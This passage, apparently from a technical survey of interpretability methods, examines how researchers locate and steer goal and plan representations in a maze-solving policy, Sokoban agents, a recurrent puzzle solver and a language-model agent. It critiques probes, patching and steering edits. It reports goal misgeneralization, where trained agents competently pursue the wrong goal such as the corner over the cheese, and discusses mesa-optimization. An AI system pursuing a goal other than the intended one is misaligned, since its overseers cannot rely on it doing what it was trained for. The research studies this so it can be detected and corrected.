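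DAS readily found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81 to 100% of its successes got more than half of their margin from pathways that pushed neurons out of range. On subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small mostly used its own mechanism, but the larger models used the planted pathways more often.

In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions relied on neurons outside their natural ranges. The main exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement relied on such neurons when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the strongest directions of natural variation. These are only candidate cases, because self-repair can distort the clamping test and nobody knows the true mechanism.

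The low rate in unmodified models is compatible with the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz found at most sites, because an excess can occur while every neuron stays within its natural range. Liu and Chen could also have missed routes through attention, where much of the excess inside the network arises, because they clamped only MLP neurons at the final token.

### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

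DAS looks for linear directions, but some networks may store information nonlinearly, so a researcher might want to train a more flexible map between activations and an algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without any limit on the map, every network matches every algorithm for its task. The proof mainly assumes that the network solves the task, that each layer's state still determines the input, and that some state in each layer can produce each output. The layers must also have enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

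These assumptions are mild because a flexible map can itself recover the input from the state, calculate the variable, and produce a new state that leads to the required output.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can also be trained. On a name-completion task, their nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, a linear map came close only after the model was fully trained. In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, linear maps worked well in the first two layers and much worse in the third. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three, so the difference that had suggested a location disappeared.

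The proof does not guarantee that training will find a map or that the map will work on new inputs. One of the three algorithms tested on the small network stayed near 50%, probably because the map was not powerful enough. Still, the problem is the same as with an expressive probe that can learn almost any labelling. Restricting the map to straight directions makes the result more informative, but even a single learned direction can have more effect than the whole state.

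### Reporting a direction trained for a goal or plan

Suppose a researcher trains a direction so that patching it makes an agent head for a different exit. This shows that the direction can control the agent. To claim that the agent stores its goal there, the researcher should also report:

- The effect of copying the whole state at the same site, alone and together with a second site, in the same units and with an interval.
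- The training objective, and the result of retraining with one that aims at the whole-state effect. The difference between the average activations for the two exits gives a useful untrained comparison.
- Both accuracy and log odds, on situations that played no part in the training.
- How much of the effect remains after removing what the next weights ignore, freezing any attention, and clamping later neurons to their natural ranges.
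- The kind of map, and how well the same procedure works on a copy of the network with random weights.

The paired situations should differ only in the goal or plan. Otherwise the whole state also carries other differences, such as the agent's position, and its effect isn't a fair reference for the goal. If copying the whole state changes nothing, that does not prove the site is irrelevant, because the original goal may still be available from several other sites. In that case, the trained direction would support a claim about control, but not about where the agent keeps its goal.

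## The cheese-tracking channels of a maze-solving network

Researchers can steer a network without training a direction. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) redirected a game-playing agent by overwriting a single activation in a channel they had picked out by eye. To their knowledge, they were the first to pinpoint a goal representation in a trained policy network, which is a network that outputs an agent's actions.

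The agent comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. In their maze game, a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, within a region whose size varied between networks. When the cheese had always been in the corner square, the mouse later ignored cheese placed elsewhere and went to the corner. Training with larger regions made the mouse more likely to go to the cheese, but location still influenced it until the region was quite large.

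Mini and colleagues studied the network trained with cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares. It has 3.5 million weights, 15 convolutional layers and no memory. At each step it receives an image of the whole maze and outputs a probability for each move. During training, reaching the corner was not enough to earn the reward, because the cheese could be a few squares away.

When the cheese can be anywhere in a new maze, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes to the corner and occasionally to neither. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes split at a fork and the cheese lay outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A regression on three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was nearer the corner, and when it was nearer the fork in a straight line,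 even after accounting for the number of steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context. The statistics would also fit a single rule that gives less weight to cheese far from the corner, so they do not show that the network has separate parts for the two destinations.

### Eleven channels found by eye

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, or 32,768 activations in total. The team's earlier blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (March 2023), describes how the search for cheese-tracking channels began. The researchers compared the layer's activations with and without cheese in the maze, and Grietzer looked through the channels that differed. Channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When the researchers moved the cheese, the positive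 patch moved with it. They then looked through the other channels and found eleven in total that visibly tracked the cheese.

To test whether the network uses this information, Mini and colleagues replaced the eleven channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's position, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, the most probable move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when it had the cheese in the same place.

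The gap is good evidence that the network uses the cheese position in these channels, particularly since every value came from a real maze. But the 40% does not measure how much of the cheese-seeking the channels control. Two cheese positions often call for the same move at a fork, so even complete control would leave many moves unchanged.

The 11% suggests that the channels carry something besides the cheese's position, perhaps the layout of nearby walls. Some of the 11% could come from mixing two mazes, because after the replacement eleven channels carry information about one maze and 117 about another. A small disturbance can reverse the order of two moves that are almost equally probable.

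In an appendix, Mini and colleagues repeated the test on 30 mazes, using eleven other channels chosen at random as a control group. This time they measured the average change in move probabilities over all open squares.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

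Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese's position changed. But on this measure, 70% of their effect (0.88 out of 1.26) remained when the cheese stayed in the same place. They also disturbed behaviour more than the random channels did in that condition, where the hypothesis predicts almost no change. The paper calls these results somewhat weaker than expected, and suggests that the researchers may have selected channels with large effects on behaviour in general. A control group of channels with a similar overall effect would have tested this. The average also includes many squares where the position of the cheese makes little difference to the best move, which may explain why all four numbers are so small.

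### Steering with one activation

In the best-known experiment, Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and let the rest of the network run normally. The position of that activation in the 16×16 grid corresponds to a place in the maze, and the mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese.

The edit works best for targets near the route from the bottom left, where the mouse starts, to the top-right corner. For targets farther from that route, the mouse often goes to the corner instead, and in some mazes its most probable path doesn't change at all. In the comments on the blog post, one of the researchers guessed, without measuring, that editing about eleven activations would succeed about 50% of the time for targets in the top left and 14% for targets in the bottom right.

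To measure steering, the researchers removed the cheese from the maze and calculated how probable the direct route to a target square was. If the network gives the correct moves along a route of *t* steps the probabilities *p₁* to *pₜ*, the score is their geometric mean:

*normalized path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)*

In 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647 over all target squares. Setting one activation to +1.0 in each of the eleven channels gave 0.695. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit.

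### Two opposite misreadings

The +5.5 edit shows only that later layers respond to a strong signal in channel 55, which is not enough to conclude that the network keeps its goal there. Editing channel 88 has a very similar effect, and editing all eleven channels works better than editing one.

When Grietzer set the whole of channel 55 to zero in dozens of mazes, the pull towards the cheese became reliably but only slightly weaker. Other channels carry the same information and remained in place, so the small effect does not show that channel 55 hardly matters.

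Mini and colleagues call the goal representation redundant. Its redundancy differs from that of GPT-2's backup heads, which contribute more when the main heads are removed. The maze network computes all eleven channels in parallel, so zeroing one cannot change the other ten, which may have been contributing all along. Removing all eleven together would show how much of the cheese-seeking depends on them, but neither the paper nor the blog post reports that experiment.

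The rise from 0.647 to 0.695 is also larger than it looks. On a ten-step route, the extra channels double the probability of following the direct route exactly, from 0.647¹⁰, or 1.3%, to 0.695¹⁰, or 2.6%. However, both averages include squares that the mouse was already likely to reach without any edit, so neither score measures the effect of the edit alone.

The most informative comparison is with moving the real cheese. Everything the network computes from the image passes through this layer, so moving the cheese has the same effect as a whole-state patch that copies all 32,768 activations from the same maze with the cheese in the new place. The edits have a smaller effect than this, so Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they did not find.

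That is plausible, but the edits may also fall short because they raise only a single activation in each channel, which may poorly imitate the pattern that real cheese produces. The researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by copying only the eleven channels from the maze with the moved cheese, and then only the other 117. If the eleven alone matched the effect of real cheese, there would be little else in this layer to explain.

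### Selection by eye and tuning by hand

Visual inspection finds channels with a bright spot at the cheese, but it can miss a channel that marks the cheese with a dip in activation, or a position that only a combination of channels encodes. It also has no fixed threshold, so another researcher might have counted eight channels or fifteen, and eleven is best treated as the number of obvious ones.

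The eleven channels also do not all have the same effect. Editing channel 42 has a very different effect from editing channel 55 and seems to work only in certain parts of the maze. The researchers classed seven of the eleven as "effective" and edited those together at +2.3. This raised the probability of reaching a target at every distance from the route to the corner, although distant targets remained harder to reach.

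The researchers chose +5.5 by trying different strengths on one maze, and they tuned the edits to steer as well as possible. They then measured steering, so the scores show how well the edits can work at a favourable strength, not how much channel 55 contributes at its normal values. Trained directions have the same problem, but it is much smaller here because the researchers adjusted only one number. The resampling test avoids this problem by using values the network itself produced.

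### The cheese's position and the pull to the corner

One commenter on the blog post asked why the researchers described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation instead of its belief about where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied by defining cheese-seeking motivation as whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a place that tracks the cheese. By that definition, a channel that holds the cheese's position is part of the motivation. The commenter answered that editing an agent's beliefs would not reliably control its behavior if the agent had more complicated plans.

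The evidence supports the narrower claim that the channels hold the location of something the mouse often heads for. Nobody has shown that they also contain the criterion for choosing between the cheese and the corner.

It is even less clear where in the network the pull to the corner comes from. In a follow-up post, Turner, who supervised the project, calculated the difference between the layer's activations in a normal maze and in a copy with an open path to the extreme top right. Adding this difference to the activations while the mouse moved through a maze often drew it to the corner, and a difference calculated in one maze often worked in another. But subtracting it did almost nothing, and Turner could not explain why.

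This "top-right vector" covers all 128 channels, and the two mazes differ in their walls as well as in how attractive the corner is. Adding the vector therefore shows that changing activations at this layer can strengthen the pull, but not which activations normally produce it. The layer may still matter despite the failed subtraction, because the pull may have other sources there, or the vector may not match the signal the network normally uses.

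*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later study from July 2023, looked for the source of the mistake in the network's last convolutional layer. The study compared two mazes that differed in a single wall, which changed the correct first move from up to right. It identified channels in that layer that correspond to moves, such as channel 121 for "up" and channel 73 for "right". When the cheese was in the training region and channel 73 was highly active at a fork, the cheese almost always lay to the right. When the cheese was elsewhere and channel 73 was highly active at a fork, the mouse still went right 98% of the time, but the cheese lay to the right only 33% of the time.

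The author then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52%, up from 40%. This confirms that the channel pushes the mouse upwards. But moving up is rarely useful when the cheese is at the bottom, so weakening any "up" signal should help, whatever caused it. The channel is so late in the network that it already receives the result of the choice between cheese and corner. The post leaves open why these channels point to the corner. Zeroing 16 important channels in the last layer changed many moves in a test maze, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese.

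Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined a maze network from the same collection using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. With the cheese at the bottom left, the map highlighted the top-right region strongly and the cheese only faintly. In another maze, the map highlighted the cheese while the mouse moved away from it, so a highlighted place is not necessarily where the mouse is heading. They also grouped the activations in the layer that contains channel 55 into clusters, but could not match the clusters to recognisable features of the maze.

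### Other agents that pursue the wrong goal

Not every agent of this kind represents the object it was supposed to seek. In the platform game CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) found signs that the internal state of an agent trained on this game does not represent the coin. A search for coin-tracking channels in such an agent might find nothing, even though the agent clearly moves toward a destination.

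A network may also keep an old goal after learning a new one. According to a guess in the July 2023 post, the mouse first learned to go to the corner and later learned to seek the cheese, without fully losing the first habit. Brown and Young (2026) provide behavioural support for that possibility in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 96 maze agents to seek one coloured shape and then another. Preferences for features of the first shape persisted after the second stage, even for features that the second shape lacked. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in 90% of held-out pairs, but the agents need not store anything like these scores.

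A network's estimate of future reward may not reveal the goal it pursues. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that this estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When they made the wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and each time kept moving right through it, away from where the estimate was highest.

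## Plan probes and path channels in a Sokoban agent

The maze network has no memory, so it works out every move from scratch. A recurrent network keeps part of its internal state from one move to the next, so it can carry a plan forward. Researchers have looked for such plans in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

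Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the agent, a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An investigation of model-free planning*. Most later work uses a version with three convolutional layers of 32 channels each, for a total of 96 channels, each laid out like the board. Before each move, the agent runs all three layers three times, and researchers call each run a tick. A small output network then turns the last layer's state into a move. "Model-free" means that the designers gave the agent no model of the game and no search procedure. It still behaves as if it plans, solving 4.7% more levels when it has to wait six steps before its first move. Planning would explain that benefit, but so might learned rules that improve with more computation.

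### A map of arrows

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a DRC agent that solves 97.3% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. They guessed that it stores its plan square by square, so they gave every square two labels. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Either label can also be "never". For each layer, they trained linear probes to predict a square's labels from only the 32 activations at that square.

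Most squares are "never" squares, so plain accuracy is uninformative. Bush and colleagues used F1, which combines the share of predicted arrows that are right with the share of real arrows the probe finds. In the second layer, F1 for the four box directions was between 0.91 and 0.93. The same kind of probe on the raw observation scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth.

That baseline is weak because its only input is the contents of one square, so it can't use the location of the nearest target. Given a 3×3 patch, it improved to about 0.4, while the probe on the network reached 0.93 to 0.94. The gap is still large, so the network has clearly computed something about the future. But no linear probe on a small patch could trace a route around walls, so we can't infer from the gap how the network did it.

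Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a list of moves. They trained probes on a layer's entire state to predict the action a fixed number of steps ahead, from 1 to 10. These probes did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw observation, so the plan looks more like a map of arrows than a list. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) point out that a map of box arrows does not give the order in which the agent will move the boxes, or its path from one box to the next.

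### Steering with the arrows

To test whether the agent uses the map, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where it can walk a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 where it can push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. At every step, they added the probe's "never" vector to the squares on the short route. They also added an arrow vector to the first square of the long route, until the agent had followed it. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

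| Layer | Agent path: trained probe | Agent path: random vectors | Box route: trained probe | Box route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors come from untrained probes and are scaled to a similar length, which controls for the size of the disturbance. Every column uses the same trained agent, so the comparison does not show what the procedure would find in a network with random weights.

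The random results for agent paths also varied widely. In layer 3, the five sets of random vectors averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9, which is only possible if at least one set worked in more than two-thirds of the levels. Perhaps any large disturbance on the short path can make the agent avoid it. Consistent with this, success fell sharply on agent paths when Bush and colleagues left out the "never" vectors, but much less on box routes. The layer 3 result for box routes, 80.6% against 4.1%, is therefore better evidence than the higher 98.8% for agent paths.

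The vectors can also help the agent. Bush and colleagues built another 200 levels in which the agent pushes the nearest box onto a target, blocks a corridor it needs, and fails every time unless it gets extra steps to compute first. Vectors directing the agent into the corridor, or the box out of the way, often let it solve the levels without those steps. The box vectors worked well in layer 3 but did no better than random vectors in layer 2, even though the probes read box directions most accurately in layer 2.

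### Four probes and three tries

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a DRC agent of their own and tested it on a standard set of hard levels instead of handmade ones. Their square-by-square probes read 192 numbers, from all three layers together. They also changed the intervention. Adding a fixed vector can do too little when the network strongly favours another direction, and too much when it already leans the right way. They instead made the smallest change that brings the probe's output up to a chosen level α. For an activation vector *h* and a probe direction *p*, that is

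*h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²*

If α is 30, the edit raises an output *h·p* of 12 to 30 but leaves an output of 35 unchanged. For the direction probes, the edit also sets the outputs for the other directions and for "no visit" to zero.

The next table shows how well each of four probes predicts and how often the agent's behaviour follows an edit. The last column is calculated from the average effect, as explained below.

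| Probe | F1 | Average effect | Best-case effect | Expected from three independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% | 87% |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% | 20% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% | 16% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% | 13% |

Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best-case score because the agent seemed to resist pushes that would obviously trap a box, and each of these counts as a failure in the average. For the best-case score, they try all three alternatives in a position and count a success if any of them works without trapping the box.

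Three tries raise the score on their own, however. If each try works with probability *q*, independently of the others, then at least one works with probability

*1 − (1 − q)³*

For the three weak probes, this formula reproduces the best-case figures almost exactly, so those figures give no information beyond the averages. For box directions, the best-case score is slightly below the formula's prediction. It should be above it if the agent resisted only the bad directions and most positions offered a good one. The agent may well resist traps, but these two numbers do not confirm it.

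The researchers also picked the α that gave each probe its largest effect, so all the scores were measured under favourable conditions, as with the +5.5 edit in the maze network. Even so, a box-direction edit changes behaviour about half the time on hard levels, which is good evidence that the agent uses the box-direction information.

The other three probes seem to read information that the network doesn't use. The next-box probe predicts better than the agent-direction probe, but steering with it affects the agent's behavior less. The next-target probe, which comes closest to reading a goal, has the smallest effect. But a weak effect can also mean that the probe found a poor direction for something the network does use.

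### Channels that need no probe

That was at least part of the explanation for agent directions. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the same network by hand and found that they could read most of them without a probe. For instance, a channel for "box right" is active on the squares from which a box will move right. They sorted the channels into groups and edited several directly.

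| Group | Channels | What it marks | Edits that change the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Future pushes in one direction | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | Future steps in one direction | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in several directions | – |
| Grid next action | 4 | The next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The next move, across the whole grid | 99.7% |
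| Entities | 8 | Mostly targets, some boxes and the agent | – |
| No label | 21 | Nothing the researchers could identify | – |

An edit counts as successful if the agent takes any of the alternative actions, so these percentages should be compared with the probes' best-case scores. The score rose from 20.7% to 53.2% for agent movement and from 82.5% to 86.3% for box movement, where the margins of error overlap.

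A study that stopped at the agent-direction probe would thus have understated how much the agent relies on this information. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to probes giving weight to any channel that helps them predict, including channels that only correlate with the ones the network uses. Part of any edit along the probe's direction then goes to channels the network doesn't use. Directions that researchers train to change the output can instead overstate this reliance, because they can have more effect than the state that contains them.

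The comparison is imperfect because the two studies used different samples of positions and different kinds of edit. The 53.2% is probably still too low, because agent-movement channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the researchers did not filter out the moments when it was. They also did not report channel edits for the next box or the next target, so the low scores of those two probes remain ambiguous.

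The agent has several channels for each direction, but they are not all copies. A convolution with a 3×3 kernel can pass information only one square along, so having channels in successive layers lets a route spread faster. Some channels are short-term, covering roughly the next 10 steps, and others are long-term, covering 10 to 50 steps ahead. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first has happened, and then the short-term channel for that direction takes it over.

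### Erasing what the channels remember

In the 2025 study's ablations, Taufeeque and colleagues zeroed a channel's value from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current observation and the other channels. This erases the information carried over in that channel but does not remove the channel itself. They tested levels of medium difficulty.

| Channels whose memory they erased | Fall in solve rate |
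|---|---|
| All 59 path channels (box, agent and combined) | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| A random 37 of the path channels | 41.3% |

The last row shows that the number of channels does not explain the difference between the first two rows. Removing the random subset, which contained 63% of the path channels, caused 72% of the damage. The damage should have been much smaller if the 22 untouched channels could compensate for the missing ones. Assuming the random subset was typical, memory of the plan therefore seems to have little of the redundancy of GPT-2's name-completion circuit.

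The figures support the labels, but they locate the plan only loosely. The path channels make up 61% of the network's channels and occur in all three layers. The line between labelled and unlabelled channels is also unclear. When the researchers predicted each channel's activity from the current board and the future moves, the average correlation was 0.48 for the combined channels and 0.40 for the unlabelled ones. Each piece of the plan is local, however, since one direction at one square appears as a high value at a known place in a channel. Nobody has found a planner that can be separated from the rest of the network.

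The two kinds of test also rank the channels differently. The eight next-action channels have the highest intervention scores, yet they are among the 37 whose memory hardly matters. They extract the agent's next move from the path channels and pass it to the output network. Editing them controls the move because little computation comes after them, just as a network's last layer is sufficient for any output. A researcher who looked for the planner by intervention score alone would therefore choose channels that hold a single move. Memory ablation, in contrast, can understate a channel's importance. The network can recompute the next-action channels at every step, so erasing their past values has little effect even if the network could not act without them.

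Each ConvLSTM layer has a cell state and a hidden state, which it calculates partly from the cell state. Bush and colleagues read and edited the cell state of their agent with great success. In the other agent, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell state with its average at the start of every step, and performance fell by only 21%. When they did the same to the hidden state, the agent solved no levels. The two networks are not identical, but these results suggest that editing a state can steer a network well even if the network can largely do without the information stored there.

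### When the edit stops

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used the box-direction probe to steer their agent along a roundabout route in a nearly empty level, and the agent followed it for four steps. When they stopped editing on the fifth step, the agent found and took a shorter route. They report that this happens in most cases when the imposed plan is poor.

Their explanation is that the edit changes only the current square, while the activations for the rest of the board still hold information that contradicts it. The network also receives a new observation at every step and can use it to rebuild whatever the edit disturbed, so the edit overrides one step without replacing the plan.

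This weakens the case that the agent causally represents its plan, since by their definition an edit should change the later actions too, and their large test checks whether one action follows the edit. The shortcut levels come closer to meeting the definition. Bush and colleagues put an arrow only on the first square of the long route, and the agent completed the route by itself. After four steps, the probe also decoded arrows along the rest of that route. But the "never" vectors blocked the short route throughout, so the results don't show that the new plan would have lasted without them.

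In at least one case, a single edit persisted. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes for the same box into the agent's starting state, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each was two squares short of the target, the agent completed both, then kept the longer one and dropped the shorter. When the longer route was three squares short, the agent kept the shorter one instead. This result comes from a single custom level, but it shows that two plans competed and that length did not decide which one the agent kept.

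### From a plan to a search

The two Taufeeque papers differ most on whether such a competition counts as search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the agent does not search. They saw it revise its plans, but found no sign that it held two at once and no mechanism for comparing them.

The researchers had looked for a value attached to each plan. A probe on the whole board explained at least 97.7% of the variance in the agent's own estimate of future reward. They suspect that the probe counted the squares the agent would step on, which requires no comparison of plans. Probes on single squares explained between 41% and 79%, depending on the layer, and showed no visible pattern of separate values for separate routes. The number of extra steps the agent needed for a level was also only weakly related to the work done by A*, a standard search algorithm.

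The 2025 study looked at the weights between path channels and described how the agent builds its routes:

1. The weights that read the board start short stretches of route at the boxes and at the targets.
2. Other weights extend each stretch square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls produce negative values. These spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so that another route can grow.
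4. Where two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one survives.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps by intervening. In a level with two equally good routes, they zeroed the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, and both routes stayed active. In another level, they made the negative values at a wall positive, and the agent planned a route through it. Across 512 levels, the same change stopped a neighbouring piece of route from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative values in those channels also serve other purposes, such as choosing between directions.

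They also noticed that activations fade along very long routes, and predicted that stronger weights would help. Multiplying the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzag levels up to 25×25; before, it had failed on those larger than 15×15. This result is harder to dismiss than a high intervention score near the output, because it confirms a prediction based on a claim about how the route grows.

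Bush and colleagues had already suspected that the agent searches in both directions after watching the decoded arrows develop, mostly in levels chosen to make the pattern visible. They also tested its behaviour in levels where it must not block a corridor because another box lies at the far end. The agent needed no extra steps to solve at least half of the levels when the corridor was 2 squares long, and three extra steps when it was 14 squares long, as one would expect if a route has to grow back from the far end. However, when a wall disappeared and opened a better route, the agent sometimes kept its old plan. They conjecture that it treats some routes as finished and stops looking.

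The 2025 results show that the agent holds competing partial plans and selects among them, which fills one of the gaps the 2024 study reported. The remaining dispute is about evaluation. Taufeeque and colleagues now compare the strength of a route's activation to a value function, because it determines which route survives and because obstacles reduce it. They acknowledge that this strength leaves out the penalty the agent receives for each step. Shorter routes usually survive because they connect first.

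On this evidence, the agent rejects routes that do not work and keeps the strongest of the rest, which is search in a fairly ordinary sense. The evidence that it is a mesa-optimizer is weaker, because a mesa-optimizer would also have to represent its objective explicitly. The agent's preference for connecting boxes to targets seems to lie in how its weights start and extend routes. Nobody has found a stored criterion that the agent uses and that a researcher could read or replace.

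The same kinds of path channels and route-extending weights appeared in four other DRC agents that the researchers trained separately, so they are not an accident of one training run. The account does not yet explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and move another, or why shifting an obstacle slightly can change its route.

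## Probes for plans in a recurrent puzzle solver and a language-model agent

The Sokoban probes may have given some weight to channels that the network doesn't use. In the worst case, a probe can be accurate and still miss all the information that the network uses.

Suppose a network must go right when a variable *y* is +1 and left when it is −1. It stores *y* in four coordinates, each with its own random noise, but only the first affects its choice:

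*hᵢ = y + noiseᵢ*

*output = sign of h₁*

The noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.35 in the second coordinate and 0.4 in the others. The sign of *h₂* matches *y* 99.8% of the time, and the sign of any other coordinate matches it 99.4% of the time. A sparse probe, trained to use as few coordinates as possible, therefore picks *h₂*.

Changing *h₂* from +1 to −1 flips the probe's prediction, but the network still goes right. Setting *h₁* to zero leaves the network unable to choose a direction, but the probe still scores 99.8%.

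A probe that averages all four coordinates gives a different result. The smallest edit that moves this average from +1 to −1 lowers every coordinate by 2, including *h₁*, so the network turns left. This shows that the network uses *y*, but not which copy it uses, because the result would be the same if the network read only *h₃*.

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, describe the same problem with two copies and show that real models store syntax redundantly. In BERT, an older language model, each word's vector has 768 numbers. They estimated how much information the vector carries about the word's depth in the sentence's parse tree. The first half carried 2.2 nats (a unit of information), the second half 2.6, and the whole vector only 2.7, so the two halves carry mostly the same information about depth.

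To fix this, they switched off a random subset of a probe's inputs during training so that it could not rely on one copy of the information. Edits made with these probes changed how a question-answering model interpreted ambiguous sentences like "The girl saw the boy with the telescope". Earlier work with ordinary probes had found no evidence that this model used syntax. The new probes were slightly worse at predicting syntax, so selecting probes by accuracy would have favored ones that were worse for editing.

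In two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, even the new probes never changed the answer's probability by more than 1%. This null result is more convincing because the probes covered more of the copies, and because the models gave the same answer to every ambiguous test sentence anyway.

### A recurrent solver for Sudoku and mazes

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a transformer with 27 million parameters that solves grid puzzles over up to 16 steps. In each step it updates a low-level state four times and a high-level state twice, then reads its answer from the high-level state. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied versions trained on hard Sudokus, on 30×30 mazes, and on ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer from examples how to transform a grid. These are some of the variables that linear probes predicted from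 the high-level state at the last step:

| Puzzle | Variable | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | The cell's digit also appears elsewhere in its row | 88.3% |
| Sudoku | The cell's digit is correct | 82.5% |
| Maze | The cell is on the shortest route | 98.8% |
| Maze | The network's path is valid | 95.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | The transformation changes the cell's colour | 97.2% |

Some of these accuracies are little better than always guessing the more common answer. HRM fills in about 82% of Sudoku cells correctly, so always guessing "correct" would score about as well as the probe. In the maze task, only about 25% of paths are valid at the first step, so always guessing "invalid" would score about 75%, and the probe scores 84.6%. By the final step, about 92% of paths are valid. The probe's accuracy rises over the 16 steps, but its margin over guessing shrinks from about 10 points to about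 3.

Rodrigues and Kang then erased the probe directions from the state and, as a control, erased random directions instead. Both had effects close to zero. But setting the whole high-level state to zero at every step lowered Sudoku cell accuracy by 19.3 points and the share of valid maze paths by 32.5 points.

As with any single-direction erasure, this null result doesn't show that the network ignores the variables. Each state has 512 dimensions per cell, so it may hold a variable along many of them. For several maze variables, such as whether a cell is a dead end, Rodrigues and Kang retrained the probes from different random seeds. The new probes were still 78 to 85% accurate, but their directions were almost perpendicular to one another. Erasing one of these directions would leave others that predict the variable.

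They also trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each state as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. They conclude that the computation is spread across the state. However, the most active features need not be the most influential. The results were also erratic, since removing 32 features lowered accuracy by about 12 points, far more than removing 50.

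The maze results also depend heavily on the metric. When valid paths fell by 32.5 points, token accuracy (the share of all cells labelled correctly) fell by only 0.8 points, or about seven cells in a 900-cell maze. Most cells are walls or open squares that the network only has to copy, but one wrong cell on the route can break the path. A researcher who measured only token accuracy might have concluded that the network had a backup for the high-level state.

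The effect also depends on the kind of intervention. Zeroing the low-level state at any single step lowered the share of valid paths by at most 4.5 percentage points. Replacing it with the state from another maze lowered the share by 43 to 56 points from step 4 onwards. Like the Sokoban agent with its next-action channels, the network can apparently rebuild a missing state, since it receives the maze again at every update, but it recovers less well from a wrong one.

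### Decoding a language model's route

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for plans in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a grid and chose one move at a time towards a goal, after writing out its reasoning. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15.

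The researchers first tried to recover the map from the model's activations. Their probes took an activation and a square's coordinates and predicted what the square contained. On 11×11 grids, a small nonlinear network was right 75.7% of the time and a linear probe 39.1%. They infer that the model stores the map nonlinearly.

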